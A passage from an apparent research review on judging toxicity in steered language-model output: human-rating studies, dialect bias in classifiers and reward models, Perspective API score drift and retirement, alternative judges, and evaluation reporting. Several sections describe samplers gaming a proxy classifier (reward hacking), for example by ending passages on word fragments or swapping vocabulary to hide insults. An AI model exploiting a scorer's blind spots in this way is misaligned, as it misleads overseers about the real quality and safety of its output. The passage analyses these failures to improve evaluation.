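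Some of the countermeasures would be easier than others to use with particles. Choosing the final particle at random according to its weight, instead of taking the top scorer, already works much like soft best-of-n. An ensemble's combined score can replace a single classifier's score in any sampler. However, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune's formulas assume independent texts, and particles that share ancestors aren't independent. In place of HedgeTune's formulas, one can still run the sampler at several values of λ and have people label the results.

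Caution would probably work better for lowering toxicity than for raising it. If only 3 in 1,000 of the base model's texts are toxic, a predictor trained on its ordinary output gets few toxic examples, so toxic text may look unfamiliar. The penalty for unfamiliar text would then hinder a sampler meant to raise toxicity, and it would be hard to tell real success from text that exploits the classifier. Training the predictor on the classifier's own labelled comments, both toxic and harmless, might help. Half-finished passages from a diffusion model would also be a problem, because they look unusual even when the final text will be ordinary.

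Calibration is also harder for rare attributes. At the same toxicity rate, 2,000 random texts would contain only about six toxic ones, too few to show which toxic texts the classifier misses. Experimenters would need to add prompts that often lead to toxic output, or texts on which several classifiers disagree, and then account for the non-random selection.

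## Human ratings and unequal effects

A gold model's score can't establish whether people would find steered text less toxic. In 2021, three groups asked people directly. Liu and colleagues did so for DExperts. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind collected ratings of text from one base model under several detoxification methods. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined whether detoxified models work equally well on different dialects.

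The base models in these ratings had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Each group tested gradient-free methods alongside others.

| Study | Gradient-free | Gradients during generation | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DExperts, GeDi | PPLM | Further training on non-toxic text |
| Welbl and colleagues | Best of up to 4 texts | PPLM | Filtered training data |
| Xu and colleagues | GeDi, best-of-10 | PPLM | Further training on non-toxic text |

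### Pairwise comparisons of DExperts

Liu and colleagues used 120 non-toxic prompts to compare DExperts with PPLM, GeDi, unsteered GPT-2 Large and a model trained further on non-toxic text. Each model produced two continuations per prompt, giving 240 pairs for each comparison. Three crowdworkers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, more fluent and more topical, meaning it followed naturally and logically from the prompt. They could also call a tie.

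The workers picked DExperts as less toxic more often than each of the alternatives. They picked it 10% more often than they picked unsteered GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. DExperts' higher perplexity, 32.4 compared with 25.5 for GPT-2, had suggested some loss of fluency.

The workers saw single continuations of harmless prompts, and most such continuations are probably inoffensive with or without steering. This may explain why the 10% margin looks small next to the drop Perspective measured, from 52% to 13%, in the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. The margin is also uncertain. If it means 10 percentage points, and half of the judgements were ties, it is only about two standard errors from zero over 240 pairs.

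Topicality mattered most in the sentiment experiments. When the task was to continue a negative prompt positively, the workers rated DExperts more topical and more fluent than every alternative, including unsteered GPT-2. When the task was to continue a positive prompt negatively, GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment but was much worse on topicality and fluency, which a sentiment score alone would not have shown.

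### Ratings before and after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text. Their gradient-free method generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a BERT classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none scores that low. BERT is the steering classifier, and Perspective is the holdout. They also trained models on data without documents that had a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.

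The researchers collected ratings of 300 continuations per setting from a pool of 49 people, with at least three people rating each text. The raters also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. "Toxic" and "very toxic" counted as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and the researchers dropped the 1% of answers that were "not sure". Detoxified models produce few texts with high Perspective scores, so the researchers oversampled those texts and weighted the ratings to compensate.

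According to the raters, the methods reduced toxicity, and settings with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human scores too. The true reward therefore moved in the intended direction, with no sign of reward hacking at these strengths. Text quality barely changed. Raters found 93% of the filtered texts consistent with the prompt, and 92% of the unmodified model's. PPLM also did well on quality, but the researchers had removed its most repetitive output before the raters saw it.

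Human and automatic ratings agreed less consistently on individual texts. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings of the texts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Setting | BERT and raters | Perspective and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Best of up to 4 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.54 | 0.30 |
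| Strictest training filter, best of up to 4 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| All three methods | 0.60 | 0.49 |

With the best-of-4 filter alone, BERT's correlation with the raters held up and Perspective's fell, even though BERT is the steering classifier and selection might be expected to affect it most. This is mildly reassuring about weak selection, but with 300 texts each figure is uncertain by about 0.05. A correlation can also fall because few toxic texts remain, which leaves less variation in toxicity to detect. But in the last row toxicity was lowest and the correlations were high again, which doesn't fit that explanation, so it would be rash to infer a simple trend from the table.

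### The texts Perspective still flagged

The change is much clearer among continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75. After strong detoxification, the raters considered most of these harmless, and the mismatch grew as Welbl and colleagues strengthened or combined the methods. False alarms included a review of a beer "with a hint of spiciness", which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+". Combining all three methods left only three texts in this range, too few for an estimate.

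This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose it flags 300 toxic texts and 50 harmless ones, so 86% of its flags are correct. A detoxification method then removes 95% of the toxic texts but only 20% of the harmless ones, leaving 15 toxic and 40 harmless. Now only 27% of the flags are correct. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) disputes. Even a score calibrated on ordinary text would no longer be calibrated on the detoxified text.

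The flagged texts often contained identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear.

False alarms make a detoxified model look more toxic than it is. A sampler that lowers toxicity exploits the opposite error, in which toxic text gets a low score, and the ratings provide less evidence of that error. About 105 of the 300 rated texts in each setting came from the lowest quarter of the Perspective scale, where most of the output lies, so a single toxic text among them would change the estimate for that whole range by about one percentage point.

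### Short and cut-off samples

The usual test stops generation after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues found that this could be too little context for a judgement. The cutoff can also split a word, so that "assessment" ends as "ass" and the classifier flags it.

They repeated the automatic test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished last sentence. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one flagged continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 37% for the unmodified model, and from 17% to 4% for the model with the strictest training filter. The overall results stayed similar. Because they changed the length and the ending together, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

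For toxic prompts, Perspective's scores matched the human ratings more closely on longer text, and the correlation was low for continuations under 50 words. Length made little difference for non-toxic prompts. The raters saw text of up to 100 tokens that ended with a complete sentence.

A sampler that raises toxicity in passages of exactly 50 or 100 tokens, as in the MDLM experiments, could also exploit the cutoff. It can gain reward by ending on the first few letters of a harmless word, and nothing in the reward discourages this.

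### What detoxification does to African-American English

Xu and colleagues measured the perplexity of detoxified GPT-2 Medium on existing tweets. A rise in perplexity means the model has become worse at predicting, and so at writing, that kind of text. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so the content was the same across dialects. They also collected non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

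Perplexity rose on all of this text, but it rose more on text in the dialect and text with identity words. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity words. Some of the rise probably comes from applying classifiers trained on online comments to tweets, but that alone would not explain the difference between the groups.

Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues steered it with GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the steering strength ω, the exponent on GeDi's class probability. Much of that increase could come from a few words whose probability steering had reduced to almost zero.

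Raising scores to a power makes growth of this kind likely. If a classifier gives a word in the dialect a 0.5 chance of being non-toxic and gives its mainstream equivalent a 0.9 chance, steering shifts the odds against the dialect word by a factor of 1.8 at ω = 1 and by a factor of 357 at ω = 10.

Best-of-n can be just as lopsided even when the scores hardly differ, because it uses only their ranking. If half of a model's continuations are in African-American English, and the classifier rates each of them slightly more toxic than all the others, best-of-10 returns an African-American English continuation about once in 1,000 batches.

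As with rejection sampling, perplexity can miss this kind of bias. Welbl and colleagues calculated that best-of-4 would raise the loss per token on text about six gender and ethnic groups by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group, but even a heavily biased filter could cause a rise that small.

Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' output with unsteered GPT-2's. Each model added 30 tokens to the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three workers judged each result. The workers found all the methods less toxic than GPT-2, and all less fluent except the model trained further on non-toxic text. More than 80% found GeDi less topical.

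Quality was consistently lower on the African-American English prompts. On topicality, workers preferred GeDi to GPT-2 only half as often for these prompts as for the White-aligned ones. One GeDi continuation began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Workers always compared the output with GPT-2's on the same prompt, so GPT-2's weakness in the dialect can't explain the difference. But 50 prompts per dialect is a small sample, particularly if each prompt was used with only one of the four methods.

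Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities are also overrepresented in the toxic class. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the words themselves as signs of toxicity, and any sampler that uses its score will avoid them, whether or not it uses gradients. Sentiment data can contain similar associations.

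Welbl and colleagues compared automatic and human scores by dialect, though only for training filters. After tweets in African-American English, the unmodified model produced at least one flagged continuation 72% of the time, against 59% after White-aligned tweets. With the strictest training filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters saw no such gap, giving average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10 for the unmodified model, and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one. Each average comes from 100 texts and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the ratings could have missed a real difference of several hundredths.

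### Dialect in newer reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models of the kind used to align current language models. They translated prompts and answers into African-American English with rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then measured how often each model still preferred the answer that the benchmark marked as better. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of four percentage points, and significantly so in the statistical sense for 12. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model preferred a refusal. It preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt and answers were in the dialect.

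All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions higher than the translations. This may partly reflect awkward translations, because speakers had rated similar ones only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The models were also tested on tweets and other text that people had written in African-American English, paired with human translations. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. A newer reward model may favour either dialect, so a developer who plans to steer with one has to test it.

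Mire and colleagues did not steer any text with these models, so they did not measure how large the effect would be on steered output from a current language model. However, best-of-n with a reward model that prefers one dialect would clearly select for that dialect.

### High agreement after knowledge editing

More recent human checks of detoxification often agree well with automatic scores. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a specific behaviour, in this case complying with harmful requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the safety classifier. Two people also labelled the responses of one edited model, Qwen2-7B, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their labels matched the classifier's on 95% to 98% of responses across languages and editing methods.

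Their main English result is based on 100 responses. Before the edit, the classifier labeled 84 unsafe and the raters 88, with 96% agreement. Afterwards, the classifier labeled 7 unsafe and the raters 3, again with 96% agreement. With four disagreements and totals that differ by four, the classifier must have raised four false alarms after the edit and missed no unsafe responses. More than half of its remaining flags were therefore wrong, as Welbl and colleagues had found with Perspective.

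Agreement stayed at 96% despite this because almost every response was safe after the edit. A program that called every response safe would have agreed with the raters 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

Dong and colleagues chose Qwen2-7B for the ratings because its output degenerated least. With strong edits, several other models repeated themselves almost endlessly, as in "Car. Car. Car.", and the classifier rated this output safe. A person asked only about safety would presumably agree. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification and count repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones. High agreement on toxicity is likewise of little use for steered text unless someone has also checked that the text makes sense.

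### When the classifier picks the text

In that experiment, automatic scores helped to choose the editing settings, but the model then generated one answer per request and the classifier did not choose among candidates. A sampler uses the classifier to pick each text, so we can't infer from agreement measured on unselected text how often the classifier misjudges the texts it picks.

Suppose half of a model's output is toxic, and a classifier wrongly passes 2% of all texts and wrongly flags another 2%, so it agrees with people 96% of the time. A filter that returns any text the classifier passes also has a 4% error rate, because 2 of every 50 passed texts are toxic. Suppose instead that the sampler returns the lowest-scoring text of 16. If the wrongly passed texts get the lowest scores, 28% of the returned texts are toxic, and agreement on returned texts falls to 72%. If they get ordinary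 scores, the sampler rarely picks them and agreement on returned texts may rise, although the classifier's agreement on all texts is 96% in both cases.

The human ratings closest to this situation come from Welbl and colleagues, who tested a best-of-4 filter, and Xu and colleagues, who tested best-of-10. In both studies, raters found less toxicity than without selection. Neither study provides much evidence about a sampler that chooses among thousands of texts or resamples particles at every step with λ = 10. To evaluate such a sampler, people would need to rate text selected at several strengths, mixed with unselected text, without knowing which is which.

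Other recent ratings concern rewriting, where a model turns a toxic sentence into a polite one. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) uses native speakers' ratings of 16,600 rewrites in nine languages, showing that large-scale human evaluation is feasible. In *AraDetox* (2026), three native Arabic speakers largely confirmed the automatic scores for rewrites by Gemini and GPT models. They also found that Gemini added information in 12% to 18% of cases, and GPT in about 24% of its rewrites into dialect. Steered text has no original sentence to be compared with, so raters would have to judge such side effects from the prompt alone.

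### Who rates, and how many texts

Human ratings measure the true reward more directly than classifiers do, but people disagree about toxicity. Across all the ratings Welbl and colleagues collected, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the seven people who rated a sentence about a man killed by a motorbike, three called it non-toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure.

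The raters found the instructions unclear on satire, neutral reports of violence, rudeness toward hateful groups, and text only partly comprehensible. They also didn't know whether quoting toxic language counted as toxic. This affects how to judge IterRef, which often lowered its toxicity score by turning the prompt into a quotation. How to rate partly comprehensible text matters for small diffusion models like MDLM, which produce a lot of it.

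Disagreement also depends on the material and the scale. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that two annotators agreed on 90% of 500 French comments, and treats this figure as an upper limit for any classifier on that dataset. A classifier can exceed it, because a classifier can agree with the majority of a large group more often than two individuals agree with each other. But a reported accuracy above 90% may mean only that the classifier has learned one annotator's habits.

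Adding raters reduces random disagreement but not a bias they share. If most of them misread African-American English as hostile, their average will still be wrong, and it will agree with a classifier trained on labels from similar people. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions did not alert raters to dialect or to slurs that a community has reclaimed, but they argue that a language model shouldn't use such slurs anyway because it has no identity. Recruiting raters from the community helps, but attitudes to reclaimed language vary within communities too, as the full title of *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) indicates.

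Measuring rare toxicity requires large samples. An evaluation needs about 2,300 randomly chosen texts from each system to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in toxic texts from 2% to 1%. With three raters per text, that is 6,900 ratings per system. *CausalDetox* (2026) asks each rater to judge 60 outputs. With 60 texts and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is almost four percentage points. Oversampling texts that the steering classifier scores as toxic would reduce the number needed, but it would miss the toxic texts that the classifier scores as harmless.

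Rating toxic text is also unpleasant. Welbl and colleagues asked their raters to compare it with similar tasks without toxic language, and 62% said at least once that it was worse for their well-being.

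## Audits of toxicity classifiers and what an evaluation should report

Human ratings are slow and unpleasant to collect, so most tests of detoxification have relied on Perspective instead. The service closes at the end of 2026. Researchers have to decide how far to trust the results that depend on it and which classifier to use in future tests.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a position paper by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, traces the service's history. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as threats and profanity.

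According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised its toxicity scores against a set of texts of which half were toxic. Even if the scores were exact probabilities for that set, they would be too high wherever toxic text is rarer. In a collection where 1 text in 100 is toxic, Bayes' rule would put the chance that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic at 8%. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that a text is extremely toxic, or that 90% of readers would object to it.

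The same mismatch can distort steering with any classifier that assumes equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Suppose 0.3% of the base model's output is toxic, and the classifier scores two texts 0.90 and 0.99. After correction for the base rate, their probabilities of being toxic are 2.6% and 23%, so a sampler conditioning on toxicity at λ = 1 should weight the second text nearly 9 times as heavily as the first. With the uncorrected scores, it weights the second text only 1.1 times as heavily.

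The labels behind the score also differ from the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Jigsaw's instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. The 20-token continuations of the usual test fit within that limit, but *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a test in 17 languages, allowed continuations of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. If the limit still applied, most of a continuation that long had no effect on its score.

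### How a comment filter became a benchmark

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to sort web sentences by toxicity for RealToxicityPrompts and to score models' responses. Perspective was free, returned scores within a tenth of a second and came from a well-known company. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a benchmark that initially covered 30 prominent models, adopted RealToxicityPrompts as its toxicity test. By then, researchers needed Perspective scores to compare a new method with earlier ones.

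Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 test it as one classifier among others. The other 140 use it as a measuring instrument, 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Errors in its scores directly affect the findings of all 140.

They object that a single company decided what toxicity means and tied it to people leaving a discussion. That link is uncertain even on social media, where an experiment that removed toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. The definition fits language models even less well. A chatbot's encouragement of self-harm could get a low toxicity score if it is polite and doesn't end the conversation.

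Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers used Perspective both to build systems and to judge them. Welbl and colleagues, for example, removed training documents with high Perspective scores, then used Perspective to score the resulting model. If Perspective wrongly flags beer reviews, such a filter removes them, the model writes fewer of them, and its measured toxicity falls. Welbl and colleagues could detect errors like this because they also collected human ratings. Hartmann and colleagues give DExperts as another example of a method trained on Perspective's scores, but Liu and colleagues trained it on human-labelled comments from Jigsaw. Any bias that DExperts shares with Perspective would come from similar human labels.

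Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Hartmann and colleagues caution that these known faults don't mean it is worse than competitors that nobody can inspect.

### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The first three rows of the table show their results. In the two GPT-2 rows, the earlier scores come from Liu and colleagues and the later ones from Deng and Raffel.

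| Texts | Measure | Earlier scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| text-curie-001, an OpenAI model | Share of outputs scored as toxic | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| UDDIA, a detoxification method | Expected maximum toxicity | 0.332 | 0.236 |
| GPT-2 Large | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-2 Large with DExperts | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | 13% | 2% |

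The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to Pozzobon and colleagues' counts, although their text gives 49%. DExperts also appeared more effective under the later scores, even though its outputs had not changed. Its share of prompts with a toxic continuation was a quarter of GPT-2's under the earlier scores and a twelfth under the later ones.

Rescoring also changed model rankings on HELM. The benchmark had scored each model when it was added, so after about six months its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models then in the benchmark, 13 got a different toxicity rate and 24 changed rank. Text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points, because the models' rates were so close together.

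The UDDIA paper compared new scores for its outputs with older published scores for other methods. Later versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, which favoured UDDIA. Scoring all the outputs with the same version made UDDIA look more toxic relative to the other methods.

Researchers need to rescore the prompts as well as the outputs, because they report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and those labels date from 2020. About 10,000 prompts labeled toxic then no longer count as toxic. Moving them to the non-toxic group leaves only the most toxic prompts in the toxic group, and the moved prompts are more toxic than those already in the non-toxic group. Measured toxicity can therefore rise in both groups even though the outputs are the same. Pozzobon and colleagues saw this rise, especially for the toxic prompts.

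The old and new scores were not compared with human ratings on a large scale, so it is unclear whether the updates removed false alarms or made Perspective miss more insults. Using a single version of Perspective makes a comparison consistent, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

For this reason, Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier methods when they tested RAD, except PPO and Quark. Those two methods had used Perspective's score to train the language model, and a newer version of Perspective would have produced a different model, so they quoted the published figures. With PPO, 4.4% of prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for Quark and 1.4% for RAD at a moderate steering strength. But the newer version of Perspective had halved the rate for unsteered GPT-2, so much of RAD's advantage over PPO and Quark could come from the change of version. Rescoring their outputs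 would have put all the methods on one scale, but it would have disadvantaged PPO and Quark because they had trained on the older version's scores.

### What can replace Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check how closely a replacement matches Perspective on those texts, but not to get Perspective scores for a new sampler's output.

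Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and they warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone. Users request OpenAI's free moderation model by a name that always points to the latest version, so its scores could change without warning, as Perspective's did. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, reports that Detoxify and OpenAI's service gave substantially different toxicity rates on the same messages. Detoxify's low cutoff of 0.1 may explain some of the difference.

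Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard classify text by whether it violates a written list of rules. Jain and colleagues, whose work Jigsaw partly funded, compared Llama Guard with Perspective on model outputs in English, the only language this version of Llama Guard supported, and found a correlation of 0.78. The correlation might be lower on detoxified text, because the prompts deliberately covered the whole range of toxicity, which makes agreement easier. Where the two classifiers disagreed most, Perspective was better at catching explicit insults and hate speech, and Llama Guard was better at catching subtle unsafe content. Replacing Perspective with Llama Guard could therefore make a sampler's output look less toxic because Llama Guard misses some of the rudeness.

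Two judges can also have the same F1 score but make opposite kinds of mistakes. F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of toxic texts that it catches. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) compared Perspective and Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation test set, and both had an F1 of 0.66, but with opposite balances of precision and recall. Missed toxic text makes a detoxification method look better than it is, while false alarms do the same for a method that raises toxicity.

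*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmark classifiers on the same model outputs. Most pairs had a Cohen's kappa below 0.20. Agreement was low partly because the classifiers have different purposes, since one detects refusals and another detects successful attacks on a model's safeguards. But Perspective and a hate-speech classifier, which have more similar purposes, had a kappa of only 0.33 on outputs from RealToxicityPrompts.

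Gugg and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite prompts in the vocabulary of fields such as finance and chemical engineering, and Perspective then flagged fewer of the models' outputs. They conclude that technical vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody rated the outputs, and the models may have written less toxic text in response to the rewritten prompts. If they are right, a sampler could lower its toxicity score by changing the vocabulary and keeping the insult.

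### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge toxicity by following a definition in its prompt. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of romance-game communities, compared one such judge with older tools on Chinese Weibo posts and Reddit posts. COLD is a classifier for offensive language in Chinese.

| Detector | Weibo: accuracy | Weibo: recall | Weibo: F1 | Reddit: accuracy | Reddit: recall | Reddit: F1 |
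|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 85% | 58% | 0.45 | 93% | 39% | 0.30 |
| COLD | 91% | 20% | 0.33 | 95% | 0% | 0.00 |
| OpenAI moderation | 89% | 12% | 0.18 | 95% | 6% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 96% | 80% | 0.82 | 98% | 57% | 0.64 |

DeepSeek-V3 was clearly the best detector on both sites, but it missed 43% of the toxic Reddit posts. COLD caught none of the toxic Reddit posts, yet it was 95% accurate on Reddit because so few posts there were toxic.

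Two other studies are also encouraging. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels when given an explicit definition and rules for borderline cases. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that language models matched the social network Bluesky's moderation service on 84% to 91% of decisions about rudeness, compared with 83% to 92% agreement among human moderators.

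Language models do much worse on slurs that a community has reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the communities concerned. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Nearly every system had a negative value on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers designed it for chatbot conversations, not posts like these.

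Changing the definition helped some of the systems, but it didn't always make them better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new instruction made real abuse easier to miss. The wording of a judge's prompt can therefore change a toxicity result as much as an update to Perspective could.

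None of these studies tested the judges on text that a sampler had selected for its score.

### Languages other than English

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores aren't comparable across them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Another study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

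This makes comparisons between languages hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues measured especially high toxicity in Hindi and Czech continuations and suggest that models had too little training data and safety training in Hindi. But they scored every language with Perspective and had no human ratings, so differences between its language versions could explain part of the result. They also translated about 70,000 toxic prompts into nine languages, and the translations' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the originals. Either the translations changed the toxicity or Perspective scored it differently in the new language.

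A replacement needs to be tested separately in each language. DeepSeek-V3's results on Weibo are promising for Chinese, but they are weak evidence of how well the model would do in languages for which it had less training data.

### What an evaluation should report

No available judge is reliable on every kind of text, so readers need enough information to check a result in other ways.

The evaluation needs a judge trained on different data from the steering classifier, because classifiers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Judging RAD with Detoxify instead of Perspective wouldn't meet this requirement, because Detoxify and RAD's reward model were both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Adding a second judge helps, but both judges can still use the same definition of a violation. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard as independent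 judges of detoxification, but both sort violations into the same 14 safety categories and might fail to flag an insult that fits none of them.

Evaluations should report results for a range of steering strengths and sample counts, because a single setting can miss a decline in quality or a better trade-off between toxicity and quality. With 20 candidates per token, Deng and Raffel raised RAD's strength β from 10 to 100. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 7.6% to 0.5%, while perplexity rose only from 12.5 to 13.7. Raising β to 300 lowered the share by another 0.4 percentage points, but perplexity rose to 20.0. The effect of a given β also depends on the model being steered. At β = 50, the share was 1.4% with GPT-2 Large and 10.8% with LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model scored LLaMA's text less accurately because it splits text into tokens differently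 than LLaMA does.

Comparisons also need matched compute, including the scorer's share, because almost any method improves when it can try more candidates. RAD's results include no best-of-n baseline, but Deng and Raffel's compute estimates show what a fair one would be. With GPT-2 Large, RAD needs 4.81 billion operations per token, while generating and scoring one ordinary text takes about 1.59 billion per token, so best-of-3 would be a fair comparison. With LLaMA 65B, RAD adds less than 3% to the compute for a single text, which is too little to generate a second one, so best-of-3 would have an unfair advantage.

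An evaluation should report fluency and diversity alongside every toxicity figure, because a sampler can lower toxicity by producing worse or more repetitive text. At the strongest setting on LLaMA 65B, RAD reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 21.5% to 1.9%, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6 and distinct bigrams fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Fluency and diversity need separate measures because one can worsen while the other improves. On GPT-2 Large at β = 300, increasing RAD's candidates per token from 20 to 50 left toxicity unchanged and raised diversity slightly, but perplexity rose from 20.0 to 32.8.

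People should rate the outputs with the best proxy rewards, because a sampler concentrates the classifier's errors there. For a method that lowers toxicity, these are the texts that the classifier scores as least toxic. The raters shouldn't know the score or the method, because either could influence their judgement. They also need to rate enough texts, because even if they find no errors in 100, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

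An evaluation should report results separately for each dialect and identity group because the average can improve while one group's text gets worse, as happened in the ratings of African-American English. It should include the judge's false alarms on harmless text from each group as well as the quality of the steered output. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing disagreements between raters, by group, instead of only averaging the ratings.

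Researchers should archive the outputs and use a fixed version of every classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend releasing the generated texts with their scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they propose a control set that the maintainers rescore with each addition. If its scores change, every earlier model needs rescoring. When a language model is the judge, the version includes the full prompt and settings. The texts are more useful than the scores because a future judge can score them again. Hartmann and colleagues could leave the texts out of their archive because the original datasets are available elsewhere, but a sampler's outputs usually exist nowhere else, so researchers have to store them, with restricted access if they are harmful.

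### Laboratory tests and deployed products

Deng and Raffel's LLaMA experiment was a laboratory test on the usual web prompts, with no public users, although they describe it as a real-world setting. The particle samplers' toxicity tests were also laboratory experiments.

Perspective was long used in products and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to a reply in the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, some customers of the forum software Discourse now use language models instead to sort posts for moderators. But this kind of moderation scores comments that people have already written, whereas a sampler can keep generating candidates until one passes. Years of use in moderation are therefore little evidence of how reliable a classifier remains when a sampler selects text by its scores.

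A product that filters a chatbot's replies and tries again after each rejection is closer to the samplers described here, because it is doing rejection sampling. Its error rate depends on the number of attempts. Suppose every reply to a prompt is toxic and the filter wrongly passes 2% of them. A single attempt lets a toxic reply through 2% of the time, but allowing up to 35 attempts lets one through about half the time. To measure this, an operator would need human ratings of accepted replies, grouped by the number of attempts each took.
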